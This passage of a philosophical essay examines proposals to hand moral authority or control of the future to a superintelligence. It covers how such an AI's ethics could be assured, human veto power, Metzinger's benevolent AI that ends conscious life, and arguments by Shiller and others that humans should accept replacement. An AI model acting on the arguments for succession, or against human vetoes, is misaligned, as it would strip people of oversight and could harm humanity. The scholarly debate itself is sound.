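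Adelstein's more philosophical answer is that if your drink is poisoned and you don't know it, you have a reason not to drink it, because you wouldn't want it if you knew more. In the same way, he argues, if you would care about something after ideal reflection, you have a reason to pursue it now. But the drinker never wanted poison, so learning about it corrects a mistake about how to get what they already wanted. The environmentalist has made no such mistake. Reflection would replace what they care about, and they may see that as a loss. An AI-generated critique that another reader posted under the essay makes this objection, and adds that nobody has to accept the replacement unless they are already a moral realist. Adelstein would say that a true moral claim describes, by definition, something people should care about. That may be right, but a person can agree that they should care about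 something and still not care about it.

He also thinks the problem affects few people, because most moral realists do want to follow the moral truths, whatever these are. That conclusion seems hasty. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about their children, their friends, honesty and justice, and that caring only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is a kind of fetish. If Smith is right about ordinary good people, many of them would have something to lose from a handoff that went exactly as planned.

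### Who examines the examiner?

Even if people did want whatever was truly good, they would still need to know whether the AI had found it or had reached a mistaken conclusion. Adelstein answers that "we ask the AI", once there is some assurance that it is good at philosophy. A system that could work out the moral truths could also work out whether there were any. The proposal therefore depends entirely on that assurance.

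In other fields people get that assurance by comparing answers with results. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a thousand days, anyone can check whether about 700 were wet. There is no such result to check when the question is whether a hundred trillion poor lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. According to the critique written by the AI system, this problem is fatal because nobody can write a test to confirm that an AI has solved population ethics without already knowing the solution.

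In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that people already know many things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe, and that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. Evolution did not select humans for philosophical ability, yet they have some, so developers who aimed for it deliberately could presumably do better.

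A reader replied that our knowledge of stars beyond the visible universe depends on testing more than it seems to, because it comes from a physical theory that has passed many tests. The theory implies that the edge of the visible universe depends on the observer's position and that nothing special happens to stars there. Trusting an AI's ethics on the same basis would require a moral theory with a comparable record of tested predictions, and it is not clear what those predictions would be.

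Adelstein describes two schemes for getting the assurance. In the first, which he calls the escalating ladder, human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Because people can usually recognise philosophy somewhat better than any they could write themselves, this should produce systems slightly better than the graders. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter said it was not at all obvious that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce. On Forethought's podcast, the host Fin Moorhouse also doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. A related worry from the same discussion is that rejecting answers that humans find weird could lock in something mediocre. Adelstein tells graders to ignore the conclusions, but he allows that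 a sufficiently wrong conclusion, such as that the Earth is flat, is evidence of bad reasoning. Roman philosophers applying that exception might have marked down an argument for abolishing slavery.

The other scheme comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI. Developers would build many superintelligences that reasoned in different ways, some relying heavily on intuition and others preferring simple theories. They would test which did best in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask those the moral questions. Adelstein calls this arguably the most promising plan. It uses track records as well as anyone could, but track records in some fields can't show that skill in them carries over to another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the skill carries over to ethics, and that if it doesn't, the AI does no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no moral question. An AI that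 is right 99% of the time on checkable questions then has about a 74.5% chance of being right on the moral one. Cutting its error rate on checkable questions to one in ten thousand raises that chance to only about 75%.

Adelstein grants that moral knowledge might depend on having the right starting intuitions, which physics would not reveal, but replies that if this plan can't provide assurance, it is hard to see what could. A reader objected that people could still reason about how ethics differs from physics and adjust for it. Adelstein agreed that the plan needed more and suggested also testing the systems on philosophical cases where people are confident of the answer. This is sensible, but it relies on human moral judgement to supply the correct answers, so it works best for the questions where people least need help.

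Some people think a machine would lack the right intuitions because it has never had anything to lose. One reader asked how anyone could trust an AI to value life when it has no body and does not risk extinction. Sliwa's later paper *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* gives this some support by arguing that first-hand experience is important for moral understanding. Adelstein replies that models pick up human intuitions from human writing, and that if moral insight does require consciousness, developers should build conscious AI systems to do the moral thinking. Developers would then need to know which systems were conscious, which is another question with no known correct answers to check against.

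Adelstein also relies on agreement. If systems that reason in very different ways reach the same conclusion, it is more likely to be true, but how much more likely depends on how independent they are. Suppose three AI systems each have a 20% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If all three learned the same mistake from the same human texts, the chance is 20%, and their agreement adds nothing. The systems might also disagree. Adelstein concedes that a perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian could turn out to be equally good philosophers, which would at least give people a reason not to trust either one completely.

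Adelstein's best defence is that the AI only has to do better than humans, who rarely consult moral philosophy and often ignore its conclusions when they do. People can test part of this without solving ethics. They can give an AI the same dispute twice with the names swapped and see whether its verdict changes, or look for contradictions between its answers. An AI that did much better than humans on such tests would deserve the kind of trust that Sliwa's couple place in their friend. But Adelstein wants a handoff mainly because he thinks humans would refuse to make some of the most important decisions, and tests on familiar disputes provide the least assurance about those decisions.

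Any assurance that an AI is virtuous would also have to last. A reader pointed out that whoever controls an AI's software can rewrite its mind, which nobody can yet do to a human ruler. Adelstein answered that an AI controlled by a corporation or a state would not count as virtuous. The reader replied that its owners could make it virtuous, wait for everyone to hand over power, and then change it.

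### Older designs: letting the machine work out the goal

Adelstein's proposal is a form of what Nick Bostrom called indirect normativity in *Superintelligence* (2014). People who choose a superintelligence's goal directly will build their own moral mistakes into it. They might instead describe how to find the right goal and let the superintelligence find it. In one version, they tell it to do whatever is morally right. Bostrom knew from his own pleasure-maximising example that this could go badly for humans, and he suggested that a superintelligence might leave them the Milky Way and still achieve nearly as much good with everything else. Adelstein's deal over the solar system follows the same reasoning on a smaller scale.

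Anthropic has adopted something similar for its present models. In a passage that Adelstein quotes with approval, the company hopes Claude will be good by the standard of a "true, universal ethics" binding on all rational agents, if one exists. If not, Claude should follow whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would reach if they developed in ways people endorsed. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow the ideals in the same document, as the document's supporters would refine them on reflection.

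An older version starts from what people want, which avoids the question of moral truth. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, illustrated the idea with two boxes. You ask for box A because you believe it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one clear sense, you want box B. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what all of humanity would want in this sense if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act where these improved wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. It would also work out these wishes only in ways that people would want it to.

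The diamond example, like the poisoned drink, makes this look easier than it is, because anyone who opens the boxes can see which choice was right. There is no such check on what a person would want after a thousand years of reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions by considering things in a different order. There may also be too little data. One of Adelstein's readers, who voted for Brexit, complained that people keep explaining that choice and always get the reasons wrong, and doubted that even a superintelligence could infer anyone's real values from a vote.

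In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith sets a related standard, that AI systems should be good at the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection. This is somewhat easier to test than moral truth, because people can reflect for a while and report what they conclude. But a commenter on the piece points out that humans have no good explicit account of what philosophy is or should be. The commenter worries that AI systems could surpass people in most areas while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted, and that people might not discover this until it was too late to stop.

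### What a veto is worth

Yudkowsky considered adding a safeguard called a "last judge", a human who would review the AI's plan before it took effect and could veto it. The judge could not rewrite the plan, so nobody could use the position to impose a private utopia.

A human judge who could not understand an AI's plans might still catch some disasters. Suppose that of 100 plans the AI might propose, 50 are good and 50 are bad, and that 15 of the bad ones are plainly monstrous. Rejecting those 15 would raise the share of good plans from 50% to 59%, but any further vetoes would be guesses. This assumes that no good plan looks monstrous, which is doubtful if the AI knows something about morality that humans don't. The judge would also depend on a description of each plan. If the AI wrote the description, it could make a monstrous plan sound good, and if another AI wrote it, the judge would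 have to trust that one.

Adelstein opposes letting humans keep a veto over a wiser AI's decisions. He compares it to letting a complete beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would not improve Carlsen's play. The comparison is fair if everyone knows that Carlsen is trying to win. But suppose the beginner has bet a house on the game and suspects that someone has bribed Carlsen to lose. The beginner still should not pick the moves, but should want the power to call off the game. A last judge has that sort of power. It is valuable because the AI might have the wrong purpose, so the more certain people are of the AI, the less they need a veto.

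Adelstein wants any early handoff to be reversible, through some legal process for humans to take back control. According to the AI-written critique, probably no law could compel a vastly more intelligent mind to give up power. If so, people can rely on a veto only before the handoff, while they can still enforce it.

Even then, the judge might be out of practice. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, warns that if people leave moral questions to machines, their "moral muscles" may waste away until they can no longer question their own social practices. She also expects the moral outlooks of humans and autonomous machines to grow apart until neither can understand the other. Humans often change their moral views when something shocks them out of a habit, and she thinks machines would change theirs by calculation alone. Price and Vold, philosophers at Cambridge, fear that people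 might live in "a well-curated moral zoo" without noticing that they are confined. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, propose that artificial moral advisers should inspire people to act well instead of telling them what to do. Such advisers could help a future judge stay in practice, but they would do little for someone facing a plan that no human could understand.

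### A benevolent machine that wants nobody to exist

In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that surpasses humans in moral reasoning as well as in science. People know this and trust it. It is benevolent and fully respects the values they gave it, including their wish to increase happiness and reduce suffering. It studies conscious life on Earth and finds that suffering outweighs joy in almost every creature, by more than the creatures can detect. It also observes that nobody suffers from not existing, and concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came to exist on this planet. It believes humans can't accept this because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to go on living whatever their lives are like, so it decides to act for their good.

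Metzinger offers the story as a tool for thinking about values, without claiming that the machine is right or that this will happen. The story is useful here because it removes the usual reasons to dismiss the machine's verdict. The machine is not lying, nobody has taken control of it, and it has not misunderstood its instructions. Adelstein's deal, in which humans keep the solar system and the machine gets the rest, would not help either, because the suffering the machine objects to is in the solar system.

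Most people would probably decide that the machine had made a mistake, and this need not be bias. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the machine reasons soundly. They think a sound machine would reach this conclusion one time in a thousand, and a faulty one would reach it one time in ten. When they hear the conclusion, their confidence that the machine is sound should fall to about 50%. A defender of the machine could object that the figure of one in a thousand comes from the bias the machine has identified. People can partly check this objection. Evolution would plausibly make animals cling to life even if their lives were bad, so the wish to live is weak evidence that life is good. But it does not follow that life is bad, and people would have to trust the machine for that step.

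Other people might accept that the machine was right and resist it anyway, because they care more about particular good things, such as their children, than about being right. No assurance about the machine's philosophy would be enough for them. A few might agree to let it proceed. Rachels would say that if they agreed only because they had promised in advance to accept any verdict, they had stopped acting as moral agents.

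People planning a handoff to an AI could forbid it in advance to end humanity, whatever it concluded. This would lock in one human value on a question where humans are far from impartial. Many would find that acceptable. But once they had treated one verdict as proof that the AI was faulty, they would have to decide which other verdicts to treat the same way, using the moral judgement they had hoped to improve on.

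## If the new purposes were better, should humans accept being replaced?

Suppose people had somehow settled the agent-neutral question and found that, from no one's point of view in particular, the universe would be better if a superintelligence pursued its purposes than if humans went on pursuing theirs. It would not follow that humans should accept succession, their replacement by AI systems as the beings that shape the future. A woman may agree that a hospital would be a better use of the land than her house, and still refuse to sell. Defenders of succession disagree about whether humans should only give up control or should also die out.

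### Machines as heirs

In *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's offspring, which would carry on its culture but not its genes. Parents hope their children will outdo them, and Moravec thought people should feel the same way about these machines, give them every advantage, and bow out when humans had nothing more to contribute.

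Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that making such beings could add meaning to human lives, partly because they could provide a "collective afterlife", in which human-like lives continue after one's own death. Someone who plants an orchard, for example, usually counts on somebody being there to eat the fruit. This is a good reason to create artificial offspring but not a reason for humans to accept being replaced by them, since parents do not normally have to die to make room for their children.

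The comparison with children works less well if humans can't judge the machines' purposes. Parents who can't stand their son's music can still see that he has friends and is kind to his sister. If people couldn't understand any of a machine's purposes, they would have little reason to think of it as their heir.

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcast host, thinks a successor needs more than descent from humans. His "worthy successor" is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He stresses two traits: consciousness, and the capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists "Let the Smarter Beings Win" among the ethical objections to worrying about AI. Faggella's standard is more demanding, because a brilliant machine that felt nothing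 would not meet it. But the two traits don't ensure that a successor would be good for others, since an empire of conscious people can keep gaining new powers and harm its neighbours with them. Faggella's definition also relies on what people would prefer, which they cannot easily say about purposes they are unable to judge.

### Shiller's argument for extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*) argues, without relying on family feeling, that once people can design artificial creatures with much better lives than their own, they should arrange for humanity to die out so that the Earth's resources can support those creatures instead.

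He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and artistic insight. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings. People age, want things they cannot have, and are cruel to one another because evolution selected them for survival rather than well-being, but the minds they build need not share these traits.

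The argument also needs the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively small sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich themselves now by ruining the climate. But a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and different children to be born, so the people who later suffered from the heat could not complain that they would have been better off under that policy, because they would not have existed. If ruining the climate is wrong anyway, the reason is presumably that it produces a worse-off population instead of a better-off one. Shiller thinks the same reasoning applies to benefits. He adds that nearly every large policy has both good and bad effects in the far future, so if only the bad ones counted, almost no large policy would be acceptable.

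This leads to replacement. Suppose an island can support either a thousand humans, whose lives each score 50, or ten thousand artificial creatures, which need no farmland and whose lives each score 90. The humans' lives add up to 50,000 and the creatures' to 900,000. Even if the island could support only a thousand creatures, their lives would add up to 90,000.

The replacement Shiller proposes would be voluntary and gradual, and nobody would be asked to die early. Each generation would have fewer human children, and the last humans would have artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether people have a duty to do this, and says only that it would be "the good and decent thing".

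He also answers several objections. Struggle may give a life depth, but designers could include obstacles, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery. Medicine might perfect human beings instead, but starting from scratch would probably be easier, and humans would still need a lot of food and space. If the world would be poorer without any humans, a token number could remain in small communities.

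Shiller's argument depends heavily on the claim that replacing humanity would have a "comparatively low cost." For a couple who hope for grandchildren, or a poet who hopes for readers, the end of humanity would be a large loss. The poet would lose less if the successors read the poems, and Shiller's creatures might, because he imagines beings who fall in love and write novels. These beings would be better off than humans by a standard humans already use. A superintelligence with incomprehensible purposes would offer much less comfort, and Shiller gives people no reason to make way for it unless it, or the beings it created, would live well.

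Shiller accepts that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises. They could deny that artificial minds can be conscious, or that anyone could know they were. They could also say that something about humans is irreplaceable, or that people owe little to future generations. Shiller finds it very reasonable to doubt that we can know whether a machine is conscious, but warns that a better understanding of minds might one day remove that doubt.

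### A world with no one in it

If the successors had no experiences, they might fill the galaxy with science and engineering that nobody enjoyed. Bostrom has compared such a society to a Disneyland without children. It would have no value if value depends on how lives go for those who live them, though it could have some if knowledge or beauty is valuable even when nobody experiences it.

If we suppose that the machines' future is better, we rule out the possibility that they are not conscious, but in practice people could easily be wrong about that. Suppose the successors' lives would be worth ten times as much as the human lives they replaced if the successors were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that they were conscious would calculate that replacement was worth three times as much as keeping humans. Few people would accept extinction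 on those terms. A civilisation that might last a billion years would lose only a ten-millionth of that time if humans spent another century finding out whether the successors were conscious. So if waiting is possible and safe, even a committed defender of succession has a reason to wait.

### Barnett and Christiano on unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and economics, thinks that an impartial observer has no general reason to prefer human values to those of AI systems. He expects advanced systems to be conscious. Conscious machines might still have worthless purposes, but he expects these systems to share many human moral concepts because they learn from human writing. He also thinks factory farming shows that humans set a low moral standard. Parents let their children inherit the world without requiring identical values, and he would give AI systems some control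 of the future on similar terms. He would still prefer developers to try to align AI with human aims, but he disagrees that a future run by unaligned systems would have hardly any value.

Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, considered the same possibility in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He distinguishes a being that can suffer or benefit from a being whose preferences it would be good to satisfy. A sadist can feel pain, and other people should not hurt him needlessly, but that is no reason to let him run a prison. Likewise, a machine that suffered whenever it failed to make paperclips might deserve some consideration, but a universe full of paperclips would not be good simply because the machine wanted it. (Someone who values only pleasure might disagree if the machine enjoyed the work enough.)

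Christiano argues that comparing AI successors to corporations is just as fair as comparing them to children, which people who welcome them tend to do. An automated PepsiCo could spread through space pursuing some goal descended from the profit motive, and it is far from obvious that this would be worth anything.

He also warns against relying on sympathy. People feel sorry for cartoon animals, and developers can train a system to be appealing whether or not it has any feelings. Under the condition that Wykstra applied to the problem of evil, sympathy is evidence of a machine's moral worth only if people would probably not feel it towards a machine without such worth. But people probably would feel sympathy for a system that had learned to please its users, even if it had no moral worth.

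Christiano suggests that a better sign would be how the machine would act in its makers' place. Suppose it had created minds of its own and had to decide whether to let them inherit its world. If it would treat them as it hoped humans would treat it, humans might have reason to be generous in return. A machine could pass this test without sharing any human tastes. But the test mainly shows whether the machine would treat others fairly, and a machine that did so might still fill the universe with something pointless. People would also need to know what the machine would really do, and it would have an obvious motive to say it would be generous.

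The disagreement with Barnett is partly about how much of human morality a machine acquires from human writing. A machine can learn what welfare is without learning to care about it. If it does learn to care, its purposes are likely to have some value by human standards.

### Human values will change too

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. Many modern values would have shocked people a thousand years ago, and the values of our distant descendants would probably shock us, even if no machines were involved. If each generation kept 90% of its parents' values, only about 12% of the original values would remain after 20 generations, or about 500 years. Someone who objects to machines because they would share so few human values should apparently object to distant human descendants as well.

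Adelstein argues that people can either fix something like their present values permanently or let values drift. The first option terrifies him, because the ancient Egyptians might have done the same with theirs. Under the second, he expects the values that are best at spreading to last, and these may be neither recognisably human nor good. He therefore expects strange values to emerge unless somebody prevents all change, and he would rather they came from careful moral reflection by AI systems than from competition to spread.

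The dilemma leaves out the possibility of making a few rules permanent, such as a ban on torture, and letting everything else change. Adelstein replies that this amounts to his deal over the solar system, but a ban on torture would apply in every galaxy. He could answer that the ban would still make present values permanent on some of the most important questions. It would, but many people would worry much less about making that value permanent than about having made the Egyptians' views on slavery permanent.

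There may also be a difference between changing and being replaced. Imagine two villages. In one, the language changes slowly over a thousand years. In the other, everybody leaves and speakers of a foreign language move in. The first inhabitants of either village would not understand a word if they came back. But in the first village, grandparents could always talk to their grandchildren, and each generation had some say in what the next one learned.

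People who live through a change can argue about it, refuse parts of it, and pass on what they care about most. That matters more than whether the change is slow, since Shiller's replacement could also take centuries. Real history often falls short of this, because values have also spread through conquest or because the people who held them had more children. Succession could give people more of a say than they had in some of those cases, if machines and people lived together for centuries and shared schools and courts. An intelligence explosion that took a few years would leave no time for this.

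Even if some change is inevitable, people need not accept every change. A woman of 30 knows she will be very different at 80, but she can still refuse an offer to replace her personality tonight.

### Williams and the wiser aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams would have denied that anyone could settle the agent-neutral question in the machines' favour. Williams (2006) argues in *The Human Prejudice* that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who feel insignificant because space is so large are mistaken, since there is no test of cosmic importance for humans to fail. Humans are important to humans, and when people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware the victims are.

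Peter Singer and others call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams sees a difference, because racists who had to justify themselves made further claims, usually false ones about intelligence or character, while "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Singer would rather rely on properties such as self-awareness and rationality, but Williams asks why those should matter. If they matter because people value them, then being human matters too, since people also value that. If they matter because the universe is simply better for containing them, the argument again depends on the cosmic point of view.

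Defenders of impartiality often appeal to an ideal observer, who knows everything and cares equally about everyone's suffering. Williams thinks that anyone who really took in the suffering of every creature at once would find it unendurable and want to destroy the planet. Metzinger's imaginary superintelligence reaches a similar conclusion more calmly. Williams takes the result as a reason to distrust the ideal observer.

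Williams then imagines that aliens arrive who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that peace requires management, so they propose to painlessly remove human prejudices and the parts of human culture that cause trouble. Some humans would collaborate on principle, while others would resist and call on people to defend humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would appeal to an ethical idea that people already have, loyalty to their own kind. Humans have never needed to spell it out because no other species can argue with them.

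A superintelligence would be able to argue with humans, and Williams's last case is close to that situation. In it, wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that things in this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams does not see how the human collaborators could confidently refuse, because their reluctance might be one more selfish prejudice. He thinks the only question left by then is "Which side are you on?"

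The question does not refute anyone, because a collaborator could answer it by naming the other side. But it does show how much a person gives up by promising to follow impartial reasons wherever they lead. Shared moral principles might not help the collaborators either. Williams points out that two species could agree on their principles and still be too different to live together, in which case it might be best to sign a non-aggression pact and live apart.

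Loyalty to one's own kind has also often come with lies and violence, as Williams mentions. Someone could reasonably ask why loyalty to the species is better than loyalty to a race, beyond the fact that the species includes more people.

### Savulescu's reply

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu raised this question in a chapter subtitled *What Do We Owe the Gods?* Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out Savulescu's objections to Williams and defends Williams against them. Savulescu is a personist, who thinks that being a person matters, with capacities such as consciousness and rationality. He says being human is only a matter of chromosomes or of who can breed with whom. He asks readers to imagine that half the population turned out to be made of silicon. People would probably care about their silicon neighbours as much as before, so he concludes that species cannot be what matters.

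Grau answers that people do not ordinarily use the geneticist's idea of a human being. The silicon neighbours would count as human in the ordinary sense because they had lived human lives among other humans. He notes that Tatiana Patrone reads Williams the same way in *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013).

This is a good answer, but it makes Williams less useful to someone who wants to exclude machines. If a silicon neighbour can be "one of us", perhaps a machine that has grown up in a human family can be too, and Moravec's heirs might be on the human side. A superintelligence whose purposes nobody could understand would have a much weaker claim to be one of us.

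Savulescu also thinks that some reasons do not depend on what anyone cares about. He holds that pain is bad, which gives people a reason to relieve it whether or not they want to. Otherwise, he argues, parents who did not care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau replies that, on Williams's view, people can discover reasons by deliberating from their existing loyalties and feelings, so an indifferent parent might well have a reason. He adds that if reasons of Savulescu's kind exist, humans could have such a reason to care about humanity.

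Savulescu and Singer make the same objection about the ideal observer, who would take in happiness as well as suffering and would want to destroy the planet only if the suffering outweighed the happiness. Grau doubts that the happiness would console anyone who felt all that suffering, and recalls the scene in *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Alyosha refuses to build a happy world on the torture of one child. Grau thinks that no sane person could occupy the observer's position, and that it is therefore a poor guide to life. Savulescu and Singer have the stronger argument. Impartiality doesn't require feeling all the suffering, just as a health minister can compare the deaths from two diseases without feeling every one of them.

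Savulescu later considered a more modest form of loyalty with Pugh and Kahane. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) begins with a familiar case in which two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other, and you can reach only one side. Many people think you may save your brother. You could not justify saving one stranger instead of two by saying that the one was of your race, so partiality needs an attachment that is itself valuable. They were writing about altering human nature rather than ending it, and they conclude that partiality for humanity could at most set limits on enhancement.

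Partiality toward humans may not limit succession if it only gives human lives extra weight. Suppose people may count a human life ten times as much as a successor's. A thousand human lives that score 50 each then count for 500,000, which is still less than the 900,000 of Shiller's ten thousand creatures, and defenders of succession usually have far larger numbers in mind. To reject succession in such cases, a loyal human has to claim something stronger, such as a right not to give up everything they care about, however much good it would do. The woman who refuses to sell her house claims a right of this kind, and most people would not deny her that right just because the hospital was large.

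### Cohen and keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offers a reason to keep humanity that does not depend on taking sides. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people value some things as the particular things they are, not only for how much value they have. Pugh and his co-authors give the example of a builder who offers to replace the Great Pyramid with a finer one on the same spot. Many people would refuse. People also value things because of a special relation to them, as a family may keep a shabby table it has eaten at for 30 years.

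Cohen applied both ideas to human beings, who are valuable and are also, as he put it, "us". He would not want genetic engineers to remove every human fault, because he thought some faults were part of what people cherish in one another. Nobody would die early under Shiller's proposal, but existing languages, cities and traditions would end. A conservative of Cohen's kind would count that as a loss even if something better replaced them.

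Pugh and colleagues suspect that this may be just a bias towards the status quo. One way to check is to imagine that the artificial creatures had come first and someone proposed replacing them with humans. A biased defender of humanity might then find replacement attractive. Cohen's conservative would want to keep the artificial creatures, which is consistent but makes the case for humanity depend on the accident of having come first. Parents' love for their own children depends on a similar accident, and few would exchange their child for a better-behaved one.

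Other philosophers think they can explain Cohen's examples without his principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that historical significance can make a thing more valuable, so the old pyramid may be worth more than the new one. A defender of succession could accept this, count humanity's history in its favor, and still conclude that the machines' future would be better. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people become attached to things and suffer when they lose them. On that account, a slow and peaceful extinction would hurt fewer people in each generation, and nobody once the last generation had died, so attachment is a weaker objection to Shiller's plan than to a sudden replacement.

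Cohen admits that a large enough gain can justify replacing something, though he thinks people should still mourn what they have lost. His principle therefore cannot rule out succession if the machines' future would be vastly better, but it does give people a reason to look for an arrangement that keeps both humanity and that future. Shiller's token communities would preserve the species rather as a zoo preserves tigers, and would lose much of what people value about human life. But his case for going further depends on scarcity, which is much less severe away from Earth. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so leaving humans the solar system, as Adelstein proposes, would deny the machines only about one star in a hundred billion. A machine that cared only about the total would still take that one too. Anyone who gave even a little weight to loyalty, or to keeping what already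 exists, would let the humans stay.

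## How should one choose when the outcome's value cannot be estimated?

People who put loyalty to humanity first can refuse to make way for a superintelligence without forecasting what it would do. Anyone who wants to decide by the consequences needs a forecast, usually to calculate each option's expected value. This is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

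Suppose a society has to decide whether to build a superintelligence, where a good outcome is worth +100, a bad one −100, and the present state 0. If the chance of a good outcome is p, building it has an expected value of 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. Someone who finds Kant convincing might put p at 0.8, which gives +60. Someone who expects competition to favour selfish machines might put it at 0.2, which gives −60. If the evidence is consistent with every value of p from 0.2 to 0.8, the expected value could be anywhere from −60 to +60, so the calculation doesn't show whether building the superintelligence is better than keeping the present state.

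### Choosing from a range

One response is to apply the principle of indifference, which treats the good and bad outcomes as equally likely because nobody has more reason to expect one than the other. This puts p at 0.5 and the expected value at 0, so going ahead is no better or worse than staying put.

But the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) imagines someone taking a book from a shelf where each cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if they are ten different colours, it is a tenth. Similarly, someone who lists the possible results of a singularity as a good future, extinction and captivity would put p at a third and get −33, while someone who lists two kinds of good future and one bad one would get +33.

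A more cautious person might judge each option by the lowest expected value that the evidence allows. That is −60 for going ahead and 0 for staying put, so this person would stay put. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) objects that this worst-case rule makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct. If p were between 0.49 and 0.99, the expected value of going ahead would range from −2 to +98, and someone following the rule would still stay put.

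Both methods replace the range with a single number. Some philosophers think a reasonable person should keep the whole range by holding a set of probabilities. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes this as suspending judgement, which is different from merely distrusting exact figures. Under what Mogensen calls the maximality rule, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. Going ahead does better than staying put when p is 0.8 and worse when p is 0.2, so the person prefers neither and may choose either.

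This lack of preference is harder to resolve than the tie that equal odds produced. A person who had set p at 0.5 would accept a bonus of 10 for staying put, but a person with the full range would still have no preference, because 10 is also between −60 and +60. Greaves makes a related point about Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical story that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Most people would just pick one, so she thinks the discomfort people feel when they have no idea which option is better must come from something deeper than having to pick arbitrarily.

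She considers a stricter rule that forbids an option if another does better at any probability in the set. This rule would forbid both going ahead and staying put, so it gives little help to a society that must do one or the other. She finds it more promising to say that there is no definite fact about whether going ahead is permissible, though she says this idea is only preliminary.

The maximality rule also has a drawback, which Mogensen illustrates with two bets from the philosopher Adam Elga. One pays $15 if something happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to make $5. But if the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, each bet on its own has an expected value between −$5 and +$10, so the rule allows a person to turn down both. Mogensen knows of no rule that is better overall, and concludes only that nobody can rule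 out maximality.

*A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who thinks the chance that pausing AI development would reduce existential risk is between 0.45 and 0.65. If a helpful pause would do as much good as a harmful one would do harm, pausing is better whenever the chance is above 0.5. That covers three quarters of the range, yet the rule still ranks neither option above the other. A defender of the rule could answer that this argument treats every figure in the range as equally likely. That would imply a single probability, 0.55, which the person had declined to give.

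### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that ignorance of this sort affects almost everything people do. An action's consequences continue for as long as there is a future, and nobody can foresee most of them. Mogensen retells a story about Johann Kühberger, a cathedral music director in Passau, who said that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Anyone who had delayed Kühberger's parents on the day they conceived him would also have changed that history. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, meaning that people have no reasonable basis for saying which of two options has the better consequences overall.

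Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and people they pass on the way home, by a few seconds. Such delays, like the climate policies in Shiller's argument, can change which children are born, and everything those children do depends on the decision to help.

All these effects almost certainly don't add up to roughly nothing. If an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance tends to grow with the number of effects. So nobody can know that helping the old lady made the world better in the long run.

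However, the unknown effects do cancel out in expected value. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past might do so in the same way, and nobody has reason to think either more likely. Greaves concludes that people can ignore such effects and help. Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference. Greaves replies that the principle fails as a universal rule but must hold in some cases, since researchers use something like it to interpret medical trials.

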